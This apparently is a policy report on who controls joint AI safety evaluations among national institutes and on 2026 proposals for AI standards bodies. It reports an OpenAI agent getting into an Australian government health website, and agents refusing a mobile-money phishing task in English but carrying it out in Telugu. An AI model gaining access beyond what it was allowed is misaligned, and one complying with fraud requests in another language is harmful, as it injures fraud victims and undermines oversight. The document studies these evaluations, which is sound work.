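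*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test of agents. Britain led one part, on hacking, and Singapore led the other, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

1. **Choosing harms.** The institutes settled on fraud and leaks partly because criminals already use AI to write deceptive emails, and because AI assistants often handle private information.
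2. **Writing tasks.** Most tasks came from public test sets in English. The testers turned questions such as "how can I do this" into instructions such as "do this for me". They also built simulated tools, so that an agent could attempt a fraud without harming anyone. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools to go with them.
3. **Translating.** The institutes translated 156 tasks and 132 tools into each of eight languages. Most began with machine translation, which native speakers then corrected. If a translator changed a name in a task, the same name had to change in the tool.
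4. **Running the models.** Singapore ran two models as agents on Moonshot, its testing software.
5. **Scoring.** Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely. Staff at the institutes then judged the same behaviour themselves, following Singapore's guide.
6. **Analysis.** Singapore led the overall analysis, and the institutes wrote chapters on the languages they had handled.
7. **Authorship.** Staff from all nine participating institutes appear as authors, with those from the two lead institutes first.

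On average across languages, one agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the other about 23 per cent. Seah and colleagues consider these figures less important than the lessons about method, because agent testing is still so new. The figures also come from a single run of each model in each language.

### Who sets the rules and who runs the machines

An institute can take part in a joint test without being able to conduct one itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what an evaluation tests, which measures it uses and how it is scored. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access the evaluation runs on.

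Design authority can be divided into framework authority and content authority. An institute with framework authority sets the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it. An institute with content authority contributes tasks, data or languages under someone else's rules. Kenya exercised content authority by contributing ten fraud tasks, while Singapore exercised framework authority through its scoring guide. Framework authority is close to the agenda-setting power of whoever drafts a board's proposals.

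The earlier test of ten languages gives examples of working within another institute's framework. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter by Canada's institute on Cantonese. One model explained how to make fake news videos of a public figure but added a warning, and Singapore's guide classed this as acceptable. The Canadian annotator thought that questionable but followed the guide to keep scores consistent across languages. Another task treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, although its Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

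Participants did have some influence over the rules. Their discussions in the languages test led to a new label for answers that nobody could sensibly score. In the later test of agents, Singapore acted on a complaint that annotators could see the automated scores before giving their own, and Australia and France proposed extra measures.

Crossing the two kinds of authority gives four combinations.

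| Combination | Controls the design | Controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained independence | Yes | Yes, or partly | A Ugandan study of speech recognition |
| Dependent innovation | Yes | No | An African-led benchmark run on American companies' models |
| Execution without design | No | Yes | The EU AI Office in the test of agents |
| Extractive collaboration | No, or partly | No | Kenya's institute in the test of agents |

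"Extractive", the name of the last combination, is a harsh word for Kenya's role. It groups Kenya's institute, which wrote tasks, analysed results and shared authorship, with African hospitals that supplied scans for a study designed in Spain. By the same rule, Canada's part in the joint tests would be extractive, though few people would describe Singapore's dealings with Canada that way. The classification is more useful for identifying what a participant lacks than for judging whether its partners exploited it.

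### What the records show

Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute did in each of the three exercises. The United States did not take part in the third, so there are 29 records. Seven are blank because the report on the pilot names only its three leaders. The table gives each institute's main role. An institute counts as a leader if it led an exercise or part of one.

| Institute | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
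|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| Britain | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Helped with analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not recorded | Led and ran models | Language work |
| Australia | Not recorded | Added to the design and ran models | Added to the design and ran models |
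| France | Not recorded | Added to the design | Added to the design and ran models |
| South Korea | Not recorded | Language work | Added to the design and ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not recorded | Helped with analysis | Ran models and helped with analysis |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Language work | Added to the design |
| Canada | Not recorded | Language work | Language work |

In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran models and built the tools for analysing the results, so they both set the rules and controlled the equipment.

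Kenya's role in designing the tests grew. In the languages test, it scored and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the test of agents, it also wrote the fraud tasks, translated the whole set and helped analyse the hacking results. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the design of that test without leading it, only Kenya had no recorded model runs. It has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having its own computing power.

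Canada is a rich country, yet its recorded role was similar. It translated, scored answers and wrote chapters on languages, and Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran models. They conclude that national income alone does not explain who runs the tests.

### How well the coding holds up

The two published reports support most of this coding, including the main points about Singapore and Kenya, but they show that Canada did more than Adan and colleagues recorded. For the test of agents, Adan and colleagues list only Farsi as Canada's language, while Seah and colleagues also credit Canada with the chapter on Telugu, a language of southern India. In both chapters, the Canadian researchers describe an additional test that ran the tasks through Granite Guardian, a small model that detects harmful requests.

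That was not one of the models being tested, but Canada did run its own test. If that test counts as running a model, Kenya is the only member with no recorded run in any exercise. The broader point about income still has some support, because Japan has no recorded runs in the test of agents, and neither France nor South Korea has any in the languages test.

The EU's position is also debatable. Adan and colleagues count an institute's own variations on a test as a contribution to the design, and they credit South Korea on that basis. But the EU AI Office, like Britain and Australia, varied the settings in the hacking tests. If the EU chose its own variations, it contributed to the design too, which leaves no example of an institute that ran tests without helping to design them.

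Kenya's contribution to the tasks may have been more distinctive than the coding suggests. Adan and colleagues name Kenya and France as the two institutes outside the leadership that supplied new tasks. Kenya wrote its ten tasks for the exercise, while France's 13 came from AgentDojo, an existing public test set.

One of Kenya's tasks was to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan telephone company, and send a customer a fake link for changing the PIN on a mobile money account. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu, so a fraud familiar to Kenyans exposed a weakness in an Indian language. Even so, Kenya's tasks made up only about 6 per cent of the set.

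Some of the records cannot be checked against these two reports. Adan and colleagues list Japan as a joint leader of the languages part and Britain as the leader of a cybersecurity part. Vij and colleagues cover only the languages part, which they say Singapore led while Japan ran independent tests. Adan and colleagues also drew on other documents from the network.

### Where automated scoring failed

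In the test of agents, one of the two scoring models disagreed with human annotators in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. For example, the scoring models treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories.

Adan and colleagues argue that the scoring tools worked worst for the participants with the least control over them. They do not claim that the lack of control caused the errors, and the evidence in the two reports is good reason for that caution. Singapore, which had the most control, wrote the chapter on Hindi. In the earlier languages test, disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, although Japan ran its own tests. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with disagreement above 5 per cent.

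Australia also ran tests, and its chapter on Mandarin reports more disagreement than Kenya's chapter on Kiswahili. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because part of the difference comes from cases that the human annotators could not score. A simpler explanation for the errors is that models handle some languages badly regardless of who is in charge, but this does not explain the result for Japanese.

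The scoring models' errors had less effect because Seah and colleagues calculated the pass rates from human judgements. Kenyan staff, using Singapore's guide, therefore had the final say on whether an agent had passed in Kiswahili. Unreliable scoring models would do more harm in a larger exercise that could not afford human annotators for every answer.

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues applied the same framework to twelve evaluations concerning Africa from 2022 to 2025. In four of them, African teams designed the tests and controlled publication but relied on computing credits or model access that companies could withdraw. Those teams had partial independence because they could not be sure of continuing.

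Only two projects reached high independence. They show that control did not have to be expensive, at least for small studies. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips, paid for by an American foundation. South African universities used paid cloud services and their own computers for a project on the language of tweets, and volunteers labeled the data.

Teams with authority over design but not infrastructure never had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, but free credits from a technology company as only partly the evaluator's. This is reasonable if the company can cancel the credits at will, but a team with a grant may still worry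 about renewal.

Two of the twelve projects are Kenya's parts in the languages test and the agents test, so the twelve are not fully independent evidence about joint testing.

### Did Kenya and Canada choose their roles?

The study relies entirely on published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. A role that no report mentions may still have existed. The documents also cannot show whether an institute wanted to run models and could not, or preferred to do something else. Three researchers agreed on each classification of the African projects through discussion. They plan to interview participants in the joint tests about how the institutes divided the work.

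The institutes have good reasons to divide the work. If each ran the models on its own equipment, differences in the set-up could look like differences between languages. Running everything in one place reduces that risk and avoids paying for the same work several times. Singapore could not easily have replaced Kenya's knowledge of Kiswahili and mobile money fraud, while Kenya may have seen little benefit in building its own equivalent of Moonshot. Seah and colleagues report that the institutes split the analysis of the hacking tests for "efficient division of resources".

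This argument is weaker when the tests go wrong. For the Telugu tests, translators wrote people's names in Telugu script in both the tasks and the tools. The agents sometimes changed a name back into English letters, so the tool could not find a match and the task failed. Technical failures affected about 14 per cent of one agent's tasks on sensitive information in Telugu, compared with 1.3 per cent in English. The people who understood the language problem were in Canada, and the main tests ran in Singapore. An institute able to rerun the main test could have corrected the names and tried again.

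Repeat tests also matter because the results may not last. The Canadian researchers found that agents often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi, apparently because they were worse at using tools in Farsi. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improve. An institute that depends on the next joint exercise cannot decide for itself when to retest them.

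Specialisation is therefore easier to defend if each institute can do the other jobs when necessary. If institutes leave testing to Singapore and its priorities change, those able to run their own tests can take the work back, while those that never learned how must accept the next exercise as Singapore designs it or stay out.

### Five conditions for a fairer joint test

Adan and colleagues turn their framework into conditions that outsiders can check against the published record. They apply these conditions to Kenya's participation in the test of agents and find that none was fully met.

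| Condition | Their finding for Kenya | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each participant leads on at least one harm or group of tasks, including the measures and scoring | Partly met | Kenya wrote ten tasks but did not set the scoring |
| Each participant gets models and computing power directly | Not met | Singapore ran Kenya's tasks |
| Written terms give participants access for several years | Not shown | The reports give no duration or right of renewal |
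| Tasks reflect local risks, and somebody checks the automated scoring in each language | Partly met | Kenya's tasks covered local frauds, but the scoring was unreliable in Kiswahili |
| Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools | Partly met | Kenyan staff were co-authors, but no document gives them a right to reuse the materials |

The fourth finding is a little severe, because Kenyan annotators did check the automated scoring in Kiswahili and found that it was poor. Adan and colleagues may reasonably want the check to happen before the main test, when there is still time to change the scoring model.

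The languages test came closer than the test of agents to meeting the condition on reuse. Its organisers put the data and measures on Moonshot, which is free for anyone to use, and both tested models were available to download. Adan and colleagues found no recorded right for Kenya to repeat the test. Kenya probably did not need special permission, but it would have needed enough computing power and staff time.

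Some of the conditions would cost very little. The leaders could write down who may reuse the materials, or let Kenya set the scoring for mobile money fraud. Having each of the ten members lead on a harm might make a single exercise unwieldy, but they could take turns over several. Direct access to computing power would cost more and would need a funder.

Several years of access would be the hardest condition to meet, because the leading institutes may not have it themselves. One agent in the 2025 test was a closed model, which its developer had not released for download. Singapore could hardly promise Kenya long-term access to such a model unless the developer, and perhaps the developer's government, had first promised it to Singapore.

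## New bodies that would seat AI companies beside governments

In 2026, companies and governments proposed or launched at least seven new arrangements for setting AI standards, testing models or cooperating on AI. Several would give AI companies a formal place beside governments, which the network of national institutes does not. A smaller government (one with no leading AI developer at home) would want to know who wrote the draft of each arrangement, who sits on the board, who pays, who may see the models, and what the government can do if it disagrees.

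In 2023 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of AI developers and outside evaluators, partly because they thought evaluation suffered from bad incentives and too narrow a range of evaluators. By 2026 the heads of the largest developers were making their own proposals.

### Hassabis's plan and the brokers' regulator

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan for an American-led Frontier AI Standards Body. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States. The industry pays for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

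Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to go through it before deploying a model in the United States. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

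Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy examine the plan in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to companies that pay agencies to rate their bonds, an arrangement that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this conflict of interest by seating more public than industry governors on its board. But public governors can also have conflicts, and these can change over time.

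A narrow public majority is easy to overturn. Suppose a standards body has six public governors and five from AI companies, and decides by majority. If the company governors vote together, they need only one public governor to join them, perhaps somebody who hopes to work in the industry later. With eight public governors and three from companies, they would need three.

A foreign government gains nothing from either split if all the public governors are American. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body judge international standards. They also point out that tests of advanced models, unlike FINRA examinations, will produce findings that matter to national security. The American government might classify those findings, in which case an ally could learn that a model had passed but not what the testers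 saw.

If the tests became compulsory in the United States, developers would probably build their models to pass them and sell the same models elsewhere. A government that wanted different tests would then be asking for changes to finished models. This resembles what Gruber called go-it-alone power, because the other governments could no longer keep the status quo.

Hassabis's plan also leaves open whether the body would have guaranteed access to models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. The three would use money from outside the industry to fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested", and let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. Company money would then buy tools for every evaluator without influencing what counts as a pass.

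### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The proposal stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies continued without the government, and on 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea.

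Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to create the body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the name was tentative and the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive.

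As of December 2026, the authority still appears to be a plan. Nobody seems to have reported a launch by mid-November, and most of the details come from unnamed sources. OpenAI has confirmed only that the three companies are working on a standards body.

FINRA is a misleading model for this version because the SEC supervises FINRA and can overrule it, whereas the authority would have no such supervisor. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers are unknown. Reports mention no seats for governments, American or foreign.

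The authority could become more important because six companies, including these three, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies promised internal controls, audits and evaluations by third parties. The companies will need auditors, and if the authority goes ahead as reported, three of the companies being audited will help decide who qualifies as an auditor.

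### Knowledge, speed and the fear of a cartel

Companies argue that they should have a leading role because governments lack their knowledge and cannot keep up with them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy criticize industry control, but they agree that people who can test advanced models properly are the scarcest resource, and that this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. Testing methods also go out of date quickly, and a certificate may be worth little after a developer changes the model.

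Computing power is also scarce outside a few countries. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to a UN scientific panel's report summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Most governments could not run very large tests on their own equipment even if a developer gave them a model.

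Companies' knowledge of their models is a good reason to have their engineers help design the tests, but a weaker reason to let companies decide which results should delay a release, since that means weighing their own profits against other people's safety. Britain's institute shows that a public body can test the most advanced models if its government spends enough and developers cooperate. As for speed, the companies kept going after the White House plan stalled, but they have not yet opened the authority.

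Critics fear that the largest developers would use safety rules to protect their position. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

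Even rules written in good faith can favour large firms. Suppose that getting a model through a review costs 10 million, including the cost of delay. That is 0.1 per cent of yearly revenue for a developer that earns 10 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns 100 million. Under Hassabis's plan, a foreign developer might also need approval from a body funded mostly by its American competitors before it could sell in the United States.

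Gomez has an interest in this argument because Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. A government regulator could impose the same costs, so the cost argument alone does not favour public control. Exempting smaller developers would reduce the problem, but the largest companies would also want a say in setting the threshold.

Even evaluators that take no money from developers can face pressure from them. Rif Saurous of the nonprofit evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). In November a panel of experts advised the state to license auditors and consider having officials assign them to companies. An auditor would then have less reason to please a company in the hope of more work.

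California can consider licensing auditors because many of the largest AI companies are based there. A foreign government could license auditors too, but it would have more trouble making a developer in San Francisco let them in.

### Whether the G7 should accept the companies' offer

The companies made their offer to governments in person before Hassabis published his plan. On 17 June, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and other firms had lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian, France. Hassabis called for a US-led standards body that would ideally cooperate closely with other democracies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged countries to "resist the temptation to splinter" in their rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to companies like his.

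In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former American communications regulator, argues that governments should accept the offer with two changes. Governments and civil society must help write the standards, and the standards must be enforceable. Otherwise, he thinks, the companies would get uniform rules across their markets and appear accountable, while governments would appear to be doing something.

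Wheeler also wants the standards to cover more than technical matters. Companies already cooperate on how AI models connect to other software, because that helps all of them. They have less reason to agree on rules about giving competitors access to computing power, or on audits of their own conduct. A body that companies control would probably concentrate on the technical rules and neglect the others. Google and Meta donate to Brookings, which says its donors do not influence its findings.

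He uses precedents from finance to argue that international standards can have real force without a world government. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that do not comply risk being blacklisted. National regulators enforce Basel III, a set of rules on bank capital written after the 2008 crisis.

Neither precedent is very reassuring for a smaller government. The Financial Action Task Force's blacklist penalizes countries, including ones that had no part in founding the task force, whereas an AI standard would have to restrain companies. Basel III works because each regulator can enforce it against banks in its own jurisdiction. If only the United States can enforce an AI standard against American developers, a smaller government may help write the standard and then have to rely on Washington to apply it.

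### OpenAI's idea of a body that includes China

In May, hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he thinks the United States could use its lead in AI to create one. He seems to have offered only an idea, and there is no public account of a board, budget or voting system.

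A body that included China would cover far more of the world's advanced developers than one limited to democracies, but it might also leave smaller governments watching two dominant members negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union gave the other members equal standing when they founded IIASA, but the institute did no secret research. The United States and China are both likely to be more guarded about access to their best AI models.

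OpenAI has since backed more modest steps. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports Appia, a project to turn international standards into criteria that third parties can check, and calls for a stronger CAISI. Shared criteria could help a foreign institute interpret an American test report, but they would not entitle it to see the report or the model.

### The September call for mandatory testing

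On 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of advanced AI. Norway's prime minister headed the list, which also included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. They wanted mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

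The leaders also asked UN members to consider a new international body that could set standards, verify that developers complied, and convene states when AI abilities crossed agreed thresholds. They said countries in every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. These proposals address a smaller government's concerns more directly than Hassabis's plan, which mainly covers what developers must do before they release a model in the United States.

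But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The signatories could refuse to let untested models into their own markets, but they could not make an American developer open a model to inspectors before releasing it in the United States. They left the membership, funding and voting rules of the possible new body for later.

### The Paris call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. This time companies signed alongside governments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, gives the same totals.

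The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. Unlike the news reports, it includes Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) says all three countries took part in the meeting, so the Dutch government may have listed attendees as signatories. The three governments may also have signed without the news reports mentioning it. Either way, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent joined the discussion.

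Developers promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer could probably keep this promise without giving access to any new evaluator. The promise adds little for institutes that already test models before release and gives other institutes no right to request access.

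Other commitments are firmer. The signatories agreed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities. A government that has written such standards can hold a company to this commitment, at least publicly. Signatories will also publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a common format in a shared repository, though someone still has to decide which findings are sensitive. The repository could help countries that have no testers of their own.

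The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the risks of AI as shared, and its signatories agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage them alone. On serious incidents, they committed to sharing information and to early warning systems, and saw value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They did not create a board or a joint budget. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked enforcement power.

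Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed both the September call, which demanded mandatory testing, and the softer Paris text. The companies may have weakened the wording, but France, the host, had not signed the September call and may have preferred softer language anyway. One advantage of the Paris text is that some of the companies that would have to carry it out signed it.

### Seats for smaller countries

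The AI for Good Global Commission includes both company executives and national leaders. President Kagame of Rwanda, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunications agency, launched it on 2 July. Its roughly 44 members include leaders from Estonia, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo, the heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Gomez is also a member, so his complaint about a cartel is evidently not an objection to companies having seats.

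The commission first met on 8 July and made the 2.2 billion people still offline its priority. Many of its government members may want this. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its own AI dialogue that month, and governments were the only group to rank building up countries' abilities first. Most other groups put safety first, as Tanner and colleagues report.

A seat on this commission therefore gives Togo an opportunity to press Amazon or Microsoft for investment, but no way to inspect Anthropic's next model. Companies can also offer training or cheap computing to the countries they prefer, whatever the other members think, much as donors can direct earmarked funds.

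China's World AI Cooperation Organization is a body of states. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. China already had CnAISDA to represent it in AI safety discussions, but the new organisation is meant to help countries cooperate on innovation and build their own AI industries. It is unclear whether companies will have any formal role.

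Experts at a private discussion that month told Tanner and colleagues that the organisation had no Western participants and few African ones. They considered it more for show than a source of clear commitments. They also suggested that China had helped other countries more by releasing models for anyone to download than through diplomacy. A government that has downloaded a model can keep testing it after a quarrel with Beijing, a kind of independence that a seat in the Shanghai organisation would not provide.

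### The five answers compared

The table shows what is publicly known about each proposal or launch. "Not public" can mean that the founders have settled a detail privately or have not yet decided it.

| Proposal or launch | Who wrote the draft | Who sits on the board | Who pays | Who may see the models | What a smaller government can do if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Hassabis | Not public, beyond the FINRA model | Mostly industry | The body's testers, up to 30 days before release | No formal role known |
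| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not public | Not public | Not public | No formal role known |
| OpenAI's global body | No public draft | United States leads, China is a member | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| September call | Not public, Dutch government published it | No body yet | Not public | Outside experts with enough access | Refuse to sign, or argue its case at the UN |
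| Paris call | Not public, France hosted | No board | Not public | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | Refuse to sign |
| AI for Good Global Commission | Not public | About 44 leaders, UN officials and executives | Not public | Not public | Object at meetings if it has a seat |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China proposed it | Not public, 29 countries signed | Not public | Not public | Stay out, voting rules not public |

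The plans that deal most directly with unreleased models have no known place for smaller governments. Smaller governments do have seats on bodies such as the AI for Good Global Commission, but these deal mostly with access to technology. The September and Paris calls recommend outside testing but have no board that could order it. None of the seven is known to give a smaller government a veto or a vote over who examines a model.

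The public also knows much more about who supports these bodies than about who will pay for them. Only Hassabis has indicated where most of the money would come from, partly because several of the proposals are only months old. But the earlier cases suggest that a government should ask about money and access before it joins, since it may have little influence over the terms once the founders have settled them.

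### Rules at home

A government that dislikes all of these arrangements can still legislate. On 10 November, the day after the Paris meeting, Australia announced that it would require developers of the most advanced models to allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and maintain security controls. The rules would apply to every such developer that wants to operate in Australia, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties", according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

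An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website in June, and OpenAI did not disclose this until late September. The government called the disclosure inadequate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) cautions that there is no draft law yet, no starting date and no definition of which companies it would cover. If Australia does pass a law giving it the right to have models evaluated, it will have a fallback in negotiations over any joint body, because it will no longer depend on that body for this right.

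One medium-sized market may not be enough to change a developer's behaviour. Suppose meeting a country's testing rules would cost a developer 5, and leaving that country would cost it 2. The developer would leave. If three such countries adopted the same rules and closed their markets to developers that refused, leaving all three would cost 6, so the developer would do better to accept the tests.

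Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr recommend this approach in a commentary that PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. They say India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members could make access to their combined markets depend on testing and audits. They also propose that governments share testing facilities, which would help those that cannot afford their own.

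The group would be hard to keep together. In the example, if one country accepts an untested model, the developer loses only 4 by refusing the other two and no longer has a reason to give way. Each government would be tempted to accept an untested model whenever a new one came out and its own companies wanted to use it. A pooled market would also not prevent an order from Washington like the one that blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models in June.

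## Whether unequal power can be designed out or only disclosed

A weaker partner has little reason to bargain for fairer rules if the stronger one can always get its way by other means. A sceptic about joint bodies could argue in four steps that this is the case:

1. The partner that depends less on a joint body has more control over it.
2. The body's rules govern only the decisions made inside it.
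3. The stronger partner can withhold what it owns, leave, or act elsewhere.
4. Closing one channel of control therefore just moves the stronger partner's power to another.

On this view, if the health ministry wins more votes at the scanner centre, the company will use its money or its scanners to get what it wants, so the ministry can at most let the public see who is in charge.

### Whether control follows dependence

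The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. Dependence increases with how much a party wants what the other controls and how hard it is to get elsewhere. Britain's AI institute fits this account. It had far more money than its American counterpart but lost early access to models, which only American companies could provide.

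Dependence predicts less well what happens in ordinary years. The United States could probably have left IIASA, the East–West research institute, in the 1970s without losing much, yet the members settled almost everything by agreement. A threat to leave also has to be credible, as the earlier bargaining example showed. As in Stone's account of the IMF, dependence may decide a serious dispute, but good rules can affect a joint body's ordinary decisions.

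### Rules that reach outside the body

Votes cover only what the board decides. A contract that courts will enforce can cover more, but only if the stronger partner agrees to sign it. The Bangladesh Accord, for example, let unions take clothing brands to arbitration.

The stronger partner also can't take back everything it has contributed. Pfizer could not erase what Israel had already learned from the vaccine study, and a developer that has released a model for download cannot recall the copies. But the stronger partner can still withhold future contributions, and in AI testing the next model is usually the one evaluators most want to see.

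### Whether blocked power finds another route

The legal scholars Samuel Issacharoff and Pamela Karlan argued similarly about American elections in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (1999), saying that limits on political donations would push the money into other channels, some less accountable. International funds give this argument some support, since states that cannot get extra votes may seek earmarking rights instead.

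But a party may lose more by exerting its power another way. Suppose the scanner company would gain 10 by overriding the centre's board on a test plan. It could do so by earmarking its grant, which would lose it 1 in goodwill, by withholding scanners, which would lose it 4 through delays, or by threatening to leave and being ready to do it, which would lose it 12.

| Rules in force | Cheapest route for the company | Cost | Gain after cost |
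|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | Earmark the grant | 1 | 9 |
| Ban on earmarks | Withhold scanners | 4 | 6 |
| Ban on earmarks, and a penalty of 7 for withholding | Withhold scanners | 11 | −1 |

After the ban on earmarks, the company changes its method, as the sceptic predicts, but it gains less. Once withholding scanners is also penalised, no route is worth using, so the company accepts the board's decision. The sceptic's conclusion holds only if another route is always worth using. That is more likely when the stakes are high. For example, if overriding the board were worth 50, the company would withhold scanners despite the penalty.

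Better design may also reduce some kinds of inequality more than others. Rost rated six AI governance arrangements and found that the power to correct a system and an institution's ability to withstand shocks seemed to improve with better design. Affected people's ability to challenge decisions was more consistently under strain. Rost was the only rater and presents these patterns as hypotheses.

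### Changing who depends on whom

The best reply to the sceptic is that dependence can change. Emerson himself described ways for a weaker party to reduce it, such as wanting the resource less, finding other sources of it, or joining with others.

Law can limit the stronger partner's power by making its contribution compulsory. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but the agency decides whether the products are safe. Companies listed on American stock markets must also pay for the board that oversees their auditors. The companies do not choose the regulators in either case.

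AI law has not gone as far. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, but each developer will hire its own auditor. California passed a law in September 2026 to recognise qualified evaluators, but the law does not require anyone to use them. Among the rules from outside the United States and China that Schwab and colleagues examined, 23 provisions set up institutes, toolkits or other testing arrangements without requiring anyone to undergo an evaluation.

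The European Union has the clearest legal right of access to a model, and draft rules from April 2026 would make that right more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, the draft covers the model's weights, the computers it runs on, and every level of access the developer's employees have. The institute thinks this would reduce the risk of long legal battles over what officials may see. The rules would not settle a conflict with an American order forbidding the same access.

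An endowment keeps a funder from threatening each year to stop paying, but only while the money lasts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before anyone ends one. But as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out, the board relies on Meta to top up the trust. Inflation can also erode an endowment, as happened at the US–Israel science foundation.

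With its own computing power, an institute such as Kenya's could repeat tests on downloadable models, but not on models that developers keep on their own computers.

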